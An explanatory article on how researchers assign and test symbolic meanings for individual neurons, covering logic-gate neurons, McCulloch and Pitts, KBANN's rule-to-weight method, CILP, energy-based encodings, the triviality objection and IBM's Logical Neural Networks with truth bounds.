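# Assigning symbolic meanings to individual neurons in neural networks

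## Neurons, symbols and truth values

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers using many small computing units called neurons, each of which outputs a single number. Assigning a symbolic meaning to a neuron means treating its number as information about something people can put into words, such as the proposition "the animal in this picture has feathers". Engineers sometimes fix this meaning in advance by how they wire or train the network. In other cases, researchers try to work out what the neurons stand for in a finished network that nobody designed to be read this way. In both cases, people still have to establish what the number measures and how to check that the words attached to it are right.

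### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then passes the total through a nonlinear function, and the result is the neuron's activation. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and nonlinear function f:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

activation = f(z)

In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. They then apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and turns 0.87 into 0.70. A more common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so the same neuron would output 0.87. The choice affects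 how people later interpret the neuron, because a sigmoid's output looks like a truth value or a probability whether or not anyone has given it that meaning. A ReLU neuron may output 40, which can be neither without rescaling.

A network consists of layers of neurons, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In practical networks, a training algorithm finds the weights by comparing the network's output with the desired output on many examples and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Ordinary training measures error only at the final output, so hidden neurons may come to track anything that helps reduce it, whether or not it has a name.

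Large language models use a type of network called the transformer. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model represents each token as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of a dozen to a hundred or so blocks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of the same textbook, describe the two main parts of a block. The attention layer brings in information from other tokens. The feedforward layer, which most researchers call the MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), then works on each token separately:

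MLP(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The matrix W₁ and the list b₁ hold the weights and biases of a layer of hidden neurons, which are the transformer's MLP neurons. Their activations are the outputs of the nonlinear function. W₂ and b₂ combine these activations into a list of the original length, which the block adds to its running representation of the token. In the original transformer, that representation had 512 numbers and the hidden layer had 2,048 neurons. The block uses the same weights at every position in the text, so each neuron produces a separate activation for every token.

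It matters where in the network units are measured. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units that could reproduce a language model's behaviour on a grammar task. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the MLP's hidden activations than when they used its output. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron individually, but not on each position in the output.

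### Propositions and logic gates

A proposition is a statement that can be true or false. Propositional logic uses connectives to join simple propositions into longer ones, whose truth depends only on the truth of their parts. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can compute each of the basic connectives. The neurons in the table below output 1 when their weighted sum is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

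| Statement | True when | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | A and B are both true | 1, 1 | −1 |
| A OR B | at least one of them is true | 1, 1 | 0 |
| NOT A | A is false | −1 | 1 |
| A IMPLIES B | A is false, or B is true | −1, 1 | 1 |

The AND and OR settings come from Jurafsky and Martin. For AND, two true inputs give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is above 0, so the neuron outputs 1. One true input gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and two false inputs give −1, so the neuron outputs 0 in both cases. For OR, the bias is 0, so two, one and no true inputs give sums of 2, 1 and 0, and the neuron outputs 0 only when neither input is true. The two gates have the same weights and differ only in the bias. IMPLIES surprises newcomers because it is true whenever A is false. For example, a dog without feathers is not a counterexample to "if it has feathers, it is a bird".

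Reading neurons this way goes back to the start of the field, when McCulloch and Pitts (1943) proposed in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* that a neuron's firing amounts to the proposition that its adequate stimulus has occurred. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, and that it fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections are active at about the same time. They also assumed that the only significant delay occurs at the connections, that any active inhibitory connection prevents firing, and that the network's structure never changes. Under these assumptions, a neuron that receives one connection from each of two other neurons is an AND gate if it needs both to be active and an OR gate if it needs only one. With an inhibitory connection, a neuron can compute "A and not B".

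McCulloch and Pitts proved that a loop-free network of their neurons can compute a formula only if the formula is false when all its inputs are false, since a neuron that receives no excitation never fires. This rules out IMPLIES, as well as NOT on its own. The bias term in modern networks removes the restriction because it works like an extra input that is always on.

McCulloch and Pitts were careful about how much their theory established. Real nerve cells learn, and the theory handled learning by substituting an equivalent imaginary network with fixed connections. They wrote of this substitution that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". The same caution applies to artificial networks, because a logical formula can match what a network does without describing how the network does it.

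Some functions need more than one neuron. The classic example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Jurafsky and Martin compute it with three ReLU neurons. Both hidden neurons have weights 1 and 1, but one has bias 0 and the other has bias −1. The output neuron subtracts twice the second activation from the first. When both inputs are true, the hidden activations are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The neuron with bias −1 is still an AND gate. The neuron with bias 0 has the same weights and bias as the OR gate in the table, but because it uses ReLU instead of a yes-or-no output, it counts the true inputs and reaches 2 when both are true. A hidden activation may therefore not be a truth value, even in a network of three neurons.

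### Assigned and inferred meaning

People assign a meaning to a neuron by fixing it before or during training. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) describes the most direct method, in which each neuron in a set stands for one simple proposition. It illustrates this with a small network of neurons A, B and C and one hidden neuron. The network encodes the fact that A is true and two rules, that C is true if A is and that C is true if B is. A could stand for "the animal has feathers", B for "the animal is a penguin" and C for "the animal is a bird". Neuron A has a bias of 1, so it is always on, and neuron B has a bias of −1, so it is always off. Either would be enough to switch on the hidden neuron, which in turn switches on C. If only A is active at the start, the first update activates the hidden neuron and the second activates C, after which nothing changes.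 The final state represents an animal that has feathers, is not a penguin and is a bird. A means "has feathers" here because the designers chose that meaning, and the wiring keeps the other neurons consistent with it. The hidden neuron has no assigned meaning and is used only to compute C from A and B.

A meaning is inferred when people attribute it to a trained network based on observation or experiment. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) provides an example, although it concerns small groups of learned image features rather than single neurons. The six pictures that one group responded to most strongly all showed overlapping feathers along a bird's wing or body, and the regions it marked were feather surfaces. A group learned by a competing method also responded to feathers, but its strongest pictures included animal hair too. Anyone who had tested that second group only on photographs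 of birds would have wrongly labelled it "feathers".

Labels of this kind are hard to get right because real pictures contain many things at once. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of methods for finding what activates a neuron, gives the example of a neuron that responds to a picture of a bird on a tree branch. The picture alone doesn't show whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch.

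### Three questions behind one number

Suppose a neuron labelled "has feathers" outputs 0.7 on a photograph. This activation is a definite number that anyone with access to the network can read. Whether it is high depends on the neuron's range. An output of 0.7 is a strong response if the neuron never exceeds 0.8 on any picture, but a weak one if it sometimes reaches 9.

How true the proposition is on this input depends on the animal in the photograph, so the neuron can be active when the proposition is false. McCulloch and Pitts gave an example based on an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin briefly produces a short sensation of heat. They designed a network with a "heat" neuron that fires if the heat receptor was active one step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier and inactive two steps earlier. After a brief cold touch, the heat neuron is fully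 active although the proposition "something hot is touching the skin" is false. Numbers between 0 and 1 are also ambiguous. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense explain, 0.7 may be a degree of truth, as when a day is fairly hot, or the probability of a statement that is either entirely true or entirely false. Some networks replace the single number with truth bounds, a lower and an upper limit on how true the proposition is.

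Label confidence is how sure we can be that "has feathers" is what the neuron stands for. It depends on evidence gathered about the neuron over many inputs, and it stays the same from one photograph to the next while the activation changes. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) shows that a plausible label can be wrong. The study generated candidate labels for the hidden neurons of an image-recognition network, then checked each label against pictures of the thing it named. The leading candidate for neuron 62 was "sideboard", but it failed the check because only about 21 percent of sideboard pictures drove the neuron to at least 80 percent of its maximum. A later candidate, "buffet", passed. Neuron 62 may well have reached its maximum on some particular picture, but that would not have supported the reading "there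 is certainly a sideboard here".

### A claim that could turn out false

At a minimum, some observation should be able to show that a statement about a neuron's meaning is wrong. This requirement is not trivial. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that if people may pair a network's states with logical interpretations however they like, every network encodes every possible body of knowledge. They compare this to the philosopher John Searle's point about minds and computers that, under a sufficiently free mapping, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

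A gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 computes AND if 1 means "true" and 0 means "false". If the meanings are swapped, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate computes OR. Nothing inside the gate favours either reading, so the choice depends on what its inputs and outputs are connected to. If the inputs come from detectors that output 1 for feathers and for a beak, and 0 otherwise, a person who reads 1 as "false" will repeatedly misdescribe pictures. d'Avila Garcez and Odense note that nobody has yet found general conditions that separate acceptable mappings from arbitrary ones. In practice, researchers fix the reading first and then test whether it predicts the neuron's behaviour on new inputs. A "feathers" neuron should respond to a feather lying on a table, but not to a cat or a branch with no bird on it.

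Assigned meanings need the same scrutiny. Designers who set weights by hand can prove that the network encodes their rules, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that later training on data may erase those rules. For example, a neuron built to mean "has feathers" may keep that label after training but respond to something else.

Assigning meanings to neurons is useful because a network's behaviour reveals rather little about how it reached its answers. McCulloch and Pitts observed that infinitely many networks can compute the same formula, so behaviour alone never identifies a single network. A classifier that recognises birds correctly in every test picture might be using feathers or branches, and the difference appears only when someone shows it a bird on the ground. If one of its neurons reliably means "has feathers", an inspector can check whether that neuron was active and whether the answer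 depended on it before such a picture turns up. Arora and colleagues argue for this kind of inspection in language models, whose internal steps may never appear in what they write. In a model that had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small sets of neurons that carried the intermediate step from city to state, and they could change the answer by altering those neurons. However, such a check is useful only if the label is accurate. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, and an inspector who reads "feathers" when the neuron is responding to hair will misunderstand why the network answered as it did.

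## Symbols built into a network's structure

Researchers can avoid guessing at a neuron's meaning by starting from written rules and calculating the weights that make a network follow them. Each neuron then has a name before the network processes any data. Researchers worked on this approach in the 1990s, mainly so that networks could learn from fewer examples. Their work shows how precisely people can build a symbol into a neuron, and how much training can then change what the neuron represents.

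### Turning rules into weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a method that turns a set of if-then rules, such as "it is a bird if it has feathers and lays eggs", into a network. The rules cannot contain variables, as in "for any x", and no chain of rules may loop back to its start. Facts the user supplies become input neurons, intermediate conclusions become hidden neurons, and final conclusions become output neurons. Each condition in a rule becomes a weighted connection.

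The weight is 4 for a condition that must be true and −4 for one that must be false. KBANN subtracts a threshold from the weighted sum, which is the same as adding a negative bias, and passes the result through the sigmoid function. If a rule has P conditions that must be true, the threshold is 4 × (P − ½). The bird rule has two, so its threshold is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

| Feathers | Lays eggs | Weighted sum | Sum minus threshold | "Bird" activation |
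|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

The threshold lies halfway between the sum when every condition holds and the sum when exactly one fails. This also works for negated conditions. For "it can fly if it is a bird, is an adult and is not a penguin", the threshold is again 6. An adult penguin gives a sum of 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, so the "can fly" neuron outputs 0.12.

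When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden neuron, which stands for "this rule applies", and connects those neurons to the conclusion. Any one rule should be enough, so KBANN lowers the conclusion's threshold to 2. The rules need separate neurons because a single neuron connected to all the conditions could activate when no rule applies. Suppose a conclusion follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, or from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. A threshold low enough for the first three conditions to activate the neuron would also let 1, 3, 4 and 7 activate it, although they satisfy neither rule.

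KBANN has seven steps. The first rewrites the rules in this way, and the second maps them to neurons and weights. The other five prepare the network to learn what the rules leave out. KBANN numbers the neurons by their distance from the input and, if the user asks, adds spare hidden neurons. It then adds inputs that an expert considers relevant but the rules never mention, puts connections of weight zero between neighbouring levels, and changes every weight by a tiny random amount. The resulting network may contain some neurons with an assigned meaning and others without one.

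The 0.88 depends on the size of the weights, so it can't be read as "88 percent true" or "88 percent likely". With weights of 8 and a threshold of 12, the same two facts would give 0.98. Towell and Shavlik chose a weight of 4 because it worked well in practice. The value also changes when rules build on one another. If both inputs to an AND neuron are themselves AND neurons at 0.88, the result is 0.74, and one more such layer gives 0.48, even though every proposition involved is true. Towell and Shavlik list KBANN's inability to express partial truth as one of its limitations. Later work on Logical Neural Networks tried to give such in-between values a definite meaning.

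### A test on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. Each example was a sequence of 57 letters (A, G, C or T), with four input neurons for each position. Their colleague Michiel Noordewier drew up 14 rules from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter needs a "contact" region and a "conformation" region. A contact region needs one matching pattern about 35 positions before the start of the gene and another about 10 positions before it.

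The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The rules alone were so strict that they rejected all 106, which made them right half the time. The researchers then trained on 105 sequences and tested on the one left out, repeating this until they had tested every sequence. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* page lists the error counts from a 1990 version of the experiment. KBANN made 4 errors in 106, a standard network with one hidden layer made 8, a method from the biological literature 12, a nearest-neighbour method 13 and a decision-tree program 19.

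A difference of four sequences is small, but the later paper gives stronger evidence for KBANN's advantage. Towell and Shavlik repeated the comparison with eleven orderings of the data and ten sets of starting weights, and found a statistically significant advantage on promoters. It was largest when data was scarce. KBANN needed about 15 training examples to get within five percentage points of its final error rate, while the standard network needed more than 50. But on a second DNA task with far more data, KBANN did about two percentage points worse than the standard network. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules for that task were too sparse, or that they kept the network from reaching a better solution.

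They also tested whether the wiring alone explained the benefit by keeping KBANN's connections but replacing the calculated weights with random ones. The resulting network did worse than KBANN and no better than a standard network. Wrong conditions in the rules did more damage than irrelevant ones. Reversing 30 percent of the conditions made KBANN worse than a network with no rules, but adding one irrelevant condition for every two original ones still left it ahead.

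The rules KBANN started with already contained most of the useful information, and their main fault was that they required a perfect match. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, dropped the conformation requirement and let each remaining pattern count as a match with up to two of its conditions unmet. These looser rules classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly without any training. Ortega chose the allowance of two by looking at the same 106 sequences, so this isn't a test on new data. When a program chose the allowance from 85 training examples instead, it averaged 92.5 percent accuracy on sequences it had not used.

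### Loops and energies

*The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999) introduced a successor to KBANN, usually abbreviated to CILP, which also accepts rules that form loops. CILP represents a rule base as an operation that turns one assignment of true and false to the propositions into another. A proposition is true in the new assignment only if it is a given fact or the old assignment met all the conditions of at least one rule for it.

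Suppose the facts are "has feathers" and "lays eggs", and the rules are "bird if feathers and lays eggs" and "animal if bird". If everything starts out false, the first application makes the two facts true, the second adds "bird" and the third adds "animal". A fourth application changes nothing, so the process has reached a fixed point. CILP builds a network that performs this operation and connects each output neuron back to the input neuron with the same label so the network can repeat it. The bird network described earlier, which settled after two updates, works on the same principle. Some rule bases never settle. With the single rule "A if not A", for example, A alternates between true and false forever.

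In KBANN and CILP, signals travel from conditions to conclusions. Other researchers have built formulas into networks whose connections work equally in both directions. One such network, the restricted Boltzmann machine, has a layer of visible neurons and a layer of hidden neurons, with connections only between the layers. Each neuron is either 0 or 1, and each combination of values, called a state, has an energy calculated from the weights and biases. The machine changes state at random but spends more time in states with low energy. To build in a formula, a designer chooses weights that give the lowest energy to the states in which the formula is true.

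Let A stand for "has feathers" and B for "is a bird", and take the formula "A and B are both true, or both false". It offers two alternatives, so the machine needs two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂:

energy = −h₁(A + B − 1.5) − h₂(0.5 − A − B)

| A | B | Hidden neurons at lowest energy | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | both 0 | 0 |
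| 0 | 1 | both 0 | 0 |

The two states that satisfy the formula have the lowest energy. The same method works for any propositional formula rewritten as a list of mutually exclusive alternatives. In this design, even the hidden neurons have clear assigned meanings, with h₁ standing for "both are true" and h₂ for "both are false".

The size of the energy gap is another number that people might mistake for a truth value. In a Boltzmann machine, a state with energy −0.5 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as a state with energy 0. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises this ratio to about 148 without changing the formula. Such a number does have a meaning in penalty logic, which d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe. Each sentence in penalty logic has a weight that represents how strongly someone believes it, and an assignment that violates the sentence receives that weight as a penalty.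 The preferred assignments are those with the lowest total penalty, so a rule base can contain contradictory sentences and still be useful. Every rule base in penalty logic corresponds to the energy function of a Hopfield network, an older type of network with two-way connections, and vice versa. The weight measures belief in a whole sentence, so it is not the activation of any neuron.

### What it means to encode a rule base

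One of these designs connects logic to networks through fixed points and another through energies, so "encoding" may not mean the same thing in each. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) proposes a common definition that relies on two terms from logic. An interpretation assigns a truth value to every simple proposition, and a model of a rule base is an interpretation that makes every rule true.

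The definition starts with an encoding map, which assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network. An aggregation rule, usually union or intersection, then takes the states that the network settles into or keeps returning to and combines their sets into one. If the combined set is not empty and contains only models of the rule base, the network is a "neural model" of the rule base. To be a "semantic encoding", the network must also support exactly the conclusions that follow from the rules. Researchers usually prove this by showing that the combined set contains all the models and nothing else.

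For the rule that A and B have the same truth value, a network that always settled with both true would be a neural model, because it never breaks the rule. It would not be a semantic encoding, because it would also support the conclusion "A is true", which the rule does not imply. Odense and d'Avila Garcez give a two-neuron network that is a semantic encoding of the rule. Each neuron has a bias of 2, a connection of −1 to itself and a connection of −1.5 to the other. From any starting point, the network ends up alternating between both neurons on and both neurons off, and those two states are exactly the models of the rule. Neither neuron ever settles on a value, so an observer could learn nothing about the rule by reading one of them at a single moment.

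In this example each neuron stands for one proposition, an arrangement that Odense and d'Avila Garcez call "neurons as atoms". It needs at least as many neurons as propositions, which becomes impossible when rules apply to an unlimited number of objects. The alternative is to let some neurons identify the object while another gives the truth value. In an image classifier, for instance, the input neurons specify the picture, and an output neuron labelled "bird" stands for "the thing in this picture is a bird".

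d'Avila Garcez and Odense sort the ways of getting knowledge into a network into four types, which differ mainly in what training can do to that knowledge.

| Type | How the knowledge gets in | What happens during training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong encoding | Designers calculate the weights from the rules, as in KBANN and CILP | The rules hold exactly at first but may disappear |
| Soft encoding | Training penalises outputs that break the rules | The network moves towards the rules but may never satisfy them fully |
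| Hard encoding | The architecture enforces the rule whatever the weights | The rule stays in force |
| Equivalence | Every network of a certain kind matches some rule base, and the reverse | Changing the weights gives a different rule base |

A common hard encoding is a final layer that selects only the highest-scoring category. This builds in the rule that exactly one category applies, so the network never outputs both "cat" and "dog", whatever it has learned. Equivalences between networks and logical systems are often less powerful in practice than they sound. Researchers have proved one between transformers and a form of first-order logic, for example, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that one can prove a matching rule base exists without showing how to find it.

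Soft encodings require a measure of how closely the network satisfies a rule, which d'Avila Garcez and Odense call fidelity. Suppose three output neurons give probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 for three propositions, and the rule requires the first two to be true and the third to be false. If the propositions are treated as independent, the probability that the rule holds is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.192. Training would then adjust the weights to raise this probability.

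### Does a neuron keep its symbol?

KBANN's training procedure does not take into account what the neurons stand for, which Towell and Shavlik list among the method's limitations. The published evidence on how training affects these meanings is mixed, and much of it is indirect.

The most favourable report comes from the same researchers, Towell and Shavlik. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) describes their method for turning trained networks back into readable rules. For the method to work, they had to assume that training does not greatly alter what a neuron stands for. When they examined trained networks, they found the meanings "usually are quite stable", although they cite earlier work by Sutton that suggests the assumption may not hold in general. This is some reassurance, but they had built the networks, knew the intended labels and needed those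 labels to be right.

The promoter results point to two kinds of change. Ortega notes that none of the rules learned in the early KBANN experiments mentioned the conformation conditions, so a neuron can evidently keep its name after the network stops relying on it. Some of the learned rules also required only a certain number of their conditions to hold, whereas the original rules had required all of them. A neuron that originally meant "this exact pattern is present" had come to mean something closer to "most of this pattern is present". The old label would still be roughly right, but anyone who took it literally would be wrong about many sequences.

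An incomplete rule base can cause a more troubling problem. The basic version of KBANN cannot add neurons during training, so Towell and Shavlik explain that it can make up for a missing rule only by altering an existing one until it covers both. The neuron for that rule then represents two things under a single label. They also describe a system by Katz that added connections bypassing the intermediate conclusions. Its networks rapidly lost their resemblance to the original rules.

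Designers can prevent or limit these changes. KBANN lets users mark a rule as a definition, which freezes the weights leading into its neuron. If those weights come directly from the inputs, training can't change the neuron's meaning, even to improve it. A milder option is to penalize moving weights away from their starting values. Towell and Shavlik describe such a penalty as a way to keep networks interpretable, though they did not use it in their experiments.

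Rules in soft encodings don't fade during training, because training itself enforces them, but soft encodings allow reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies every rule while its neurons stand for the wrong things. Suppose a network predicts "bird" by applying AND to a neuron for "feathers" and a neuron for "lays eggs", and training checks only the prediction. Because AND treats its two inputs alike, the neurons could swap meanings without changing the error. Odense and d'Avila Garcez warn that a network can be highly accurate even when its neurons have such unintended meanings, so good results on a test set don't show that the labels are correct.

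### The triviality objection

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which rule base a network encodes. The definition of semantic encoding leaves the choice of encoding map open, which brings back the earlier worry that every network encodes everything. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. A network represents a rule base if some map from the network's settled states to interpretations yields the models of that rule base.
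2. Any map is acceptable.
3. The network has at least one settled state.
4. The rule base is consistent, so it has at least one model.
5. Someone can therefore define a map that assigns the full set of models to every settled state.
6. The network therefore represents that rule base, and by the same reasoning it represents every other consistent rule base too.

The argument does not depend on the network's weights. By the same reasoning, a network built from rules about birds would represent the rules of chess just as well, so we would learn nothing about a network from being told that it "represents" something.

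Philosophers of mind know this problem from the debate over whether the brain is a computer. Searle's wall, mentioned earlier, is one version of it. As Odense and d'Avila Garcez recount, Hilary Putnam argued that any physical system can count as running any given automaton, an abstract machine that steps through a series of states. For example, a rock that warms up over an hour passes through a series of distinct physical states. Someone can list a program's states in order and pair the first with the rock's first state, the second with its second, and so on. The pairing has no errors, but only because its author wrote it afterwards to fit. It doesn't specify what the rock would have done if the program had received a different input.

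The usual reply, for both brains and neural networks, is that the map cannot be chosen freely. d'Avila Garcez and Odense review several proposals from philosophy for restricting the choice. One requires the physical states to carry information about the outside world. Another requires the relations between the system's parts to match those between the parts of the computation. Under a third, only computations that help the organism achieve something count, and the equivalent for a neural network would be an encoding that helps it learn its task.

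Odense and d'Avila Garcez add more formal restrictions. Requiring each proposition to have its own neuron rules out most arbitrary maps, because the truth value of "bird" can no longer depend on the state of the whole network. They also suggest that small changes in activation should produce small changes in interpretation.

Restrictions on structure alone do not determine what a neuron means, though. A neuron that computes AND could encode "bird if feathers and lays eggs" or "the alarm sounds if the door is open and the system is armed", because the two rules have the same form. Only the network's connection to the world can settle the choice, as with the gate that people can read as either AND or OR. In KBANN's promoter network, for example, "minus-35" is about DNA because the input neurons respond to particular letters at particular positions in a DNA sequence.

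### Exact logic without familiar concepts

In differentiable logic gate networks, which Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, the structure ensures that each neuron becomes a logic gate, and training determines which one. Each neuron has two inputs and ends up as one of the 16 possible two-input gates, such as AND, OR or "the first but not the second". During training, each neuron holds a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Afterwards, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

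During training, a neuron can be a mixture of logic gates, such as 70 percent AND and 30 percent OR. If its inputs are 1 and 0, AND would give 0 and OR would give 1, so the neuron outputs 0.3. This value reflects only how far training has got in choosing a gate. It is not a degree of truth, since both inputs are definite, or the probability of anything in the picture.

After training, every neuron has an exact logical description. If the inputs are propositions such as "pixel 14 is bright", a neuron in the first layer might stand for "pixel 14 is bright and pixel 203 is not". The image determines the inputs and the gate determines the output, so this reading isn't arbitrary. Anyone can write the whole network as a list of logical definitions and build a network from any such list, which fits d'Avila Garcez and Odense's description of an equivalence.

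Yet almost none of these neurons stand for anything people have a word for. Each layer can double the number of pixels a neuron depends on, so a neuron in the sixth layer may stand for a formula about 64 pixels. The formula is correct, but a researcher can't tell from it whether the neuron responds to feathers. KBANN's neurons had recognisable names because biologists had already worked out which patterns mattered and Noordewier had turned their findings into rules. A researcher looking for a "feathers" neuron in a logic gate network would still have to run pictures through it and record which neurons switch on.

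## How Logical Neural Networks give every neuron a range of truth

KBANN's neurons start with clear names, but their activations have no fixed meaning and training can change what they respond to. Riegel, Gray and colleagues at IBM Research set out to fix both problems in *Logical Neural Networks* (2020). Their design (LNN) has one neuron for each proposition and each connective in a set of formulas. Every neuron outputs a lower and an upper bound on how true its part of the formula is. Training can adjust the weights, but restrictions are meant to keep an AND neuron working as AND. IBM distributes the code as a public toolkit.

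### One neuron for each part of a formula

An LNN represents the rule "if it has feathers and lays eggs, it is a bird" with five neurons, three for the propositions, one for AND and one for IMPLIES. The connections follow the grammar of the formula, so the "has feathers" and "lays eggs" neurons feed the AND neuron, and the AND and "bird" neurons feed the IMPLIES neuron. A second rule about birds would use the same "bird" neuron but have its own connective neurons.

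The IMPLIES neuron represents the rule itself. KBANN has no such neuron because it stores a rule in the weights between conditions and conclusion. Because the rule has its own neuron, a user can state how true the rule is, and training can lower that value if the rule conflicts with the evidence.

Bounds of [0.7, 0.7] fix a truth value at 0.7, while [0, 1] allows any value. A single number can't make this distinction, because 0.5 could mean either "half true" or "unknown". Propositions that the user says nothing about start at [0, 1], which logicians call the open-world assumption. Many databases instead treat any missing statement as false.

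To turn bounds into plain words, the designer chooses a threshold α (alpha), which must be above 0.5 and at most 1.

| State | Condition | Example with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True | both bounds are at least α | [0.9, 1] |
| False | both bounds are at most 1 − α | [0, 0.1] |
| Unknown | the lower bound is at most 1 − α and the upper bound is at least α | [0, 1] |
| Contradictory | the lower bound is above the upper bound | [0.9, 0.1] |

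Riegel and colleagues add weaker states for bounds that fit none of these descriptions, such as "more true than not" for [0.6, 1]. A contradictory neuron has received evidence from two sources that cannot both be right, which is different from being half true.

### Calculating with bounds

The formulas for the connectives use a bias β, a weight w for each input and a function f that replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1:

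x₁ AND x₂ = f(β − w₁(1 − x₁) − w₂(1 − x₂))

x₁ OR x₂ = f(1 − β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

x IMPLIES y = f(1 − β + wₓ(1 − x) + w_y·y)

NOT x is 1 − x. When the bias and all the weights are 1, the connectives are those of Łukasiewicz logic, an established system for reasoning with degrees of truth. Other systems compute AND by taking the smaller input or by multiplying the inputs, and LNNs can use those too.

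The AND formula starts from the bias and subtracts each condition's shortfall from full truth. Suppose "has feathers" has bounds [0.8, 1], "lays eggs" has bounds [0.6, 0.9], and the bias and weights are 1:

lower bound = 1 − (1 − 0.8) − (1 − 0.6) = 0.4

upper bound = 1 − (1 − 1) − (1 − 0.9) = 0.9

The AND neuron therefore outputs [0.4, 0.9]. Its lower bound comes from the inputs' lower bounds because a truer input can never make the AND less true. NOT swaps the bounds, so "does not lay eggs" would be [0.1, 0.4]. For the same reason, IMPLIES gets its lower bound from its condition's upper bound.

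Because shortfalls add up, the AND of five propositions that are each 0.8 true has a truth value of 0. But propositions that are fully true stay fully true through any number of layers, instead of fading as they did in KBANN.

A condition with a weight of 3 counts as if the formula repeated it three times, and one with a weight of 0 has no effect. The bias controls how easy the formula is to satisfy. Raising the bias of a two-input AND from 1 to 2 changes the expression inside f to x₁ + x₂, which is the formula for OR. If training could change the bias freely, it might therefore turn one connective into another while the neuron kept its original label.

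### Reasoning backwards

An ordinary network computes outputs from inputs. An LNN can also start from the truth of a whole formula and work out the truth of its parts. Suppose x is at least 0.8 and "x implies y" is at least 0.9, again with the bias and weights at 1. The truth of the implication is 1 − x + y, capped at 1, so:

1 − x + y ≥ 0.9

y ≥ x − 0.1 ≥ 0.7

This is a graded version of modus ponens, the rule for concluding y from x and "x implies y". The same inequality also works in the other direction, so if y is at most 0.2, then x is at most 0.3. Similar calculations show that if an AND is false and one of its parts is true, the other part must be false, and that if an OR is true and one part is false, the other must be true.

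Riegel and colleagues combine both directions in what they call the Upward–Downward algorithm:

1. Known facts receive their starting bounds, other propositions start at [0, 1], and the formulas usually start as true.
2. The upward pass calculates bounds for each connective from its parts.
3. The downward pass calculates bounds for the parts from the whole.
4. If several calculations give bounds for the same neuron, the algorithm keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.
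5. The passes repeat until the bounds stop changing.

For example, suppose the bird rule is true and an animal has feathers but is not a bird. The upward pass leaves the AND neuron at [0, 1], because it is unknown whether the animal lays eggs. In the downward pass, the AND must be false because the rule is true and its conclusion is false. Since "has feathers" is true, "lays eggs" must be false, so its bounds become [0, 0], even though no one designated it as an output in advance.

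For propositional formulas, the process always converges. Lower bounds can only rise and cannot exceed 1, and upper bounds can only fall and cannot go below 0. A bound that kept moving by more than some fixed amount would eventually pass its limit, so the movements must shrink. Riegel and colleagues use this argument to prove that all the bounds come within any chosen distance of their final values in finite time. The order of the updates affects how quickly this happens but not the final values.

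Settled bounds can be wider than necessary. If nothing is known about x, both x and NOT x have bounds of [0, 1], and the formula for OR gives "x or not x" the same bounds. But in Łukasiewicz logic this statement is always fully true, because x + (1 − x) = 1. The OR neuron's bounds are too wide because its formula does not account for the relation between its two inputs.

*Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (Fagin, Riegel and Gray, 2020) gives a complete theoretical method for reasoning about such values. With a single axiom and a few inference rules, one can derive everything that follows from statements about formulas' possible truth values. *New foundations of reasoning via real-valued first-order logics* (Badia, Fagin and Noguera, 2022) extends the approach to statements about objects, such as "every bird has feathers".

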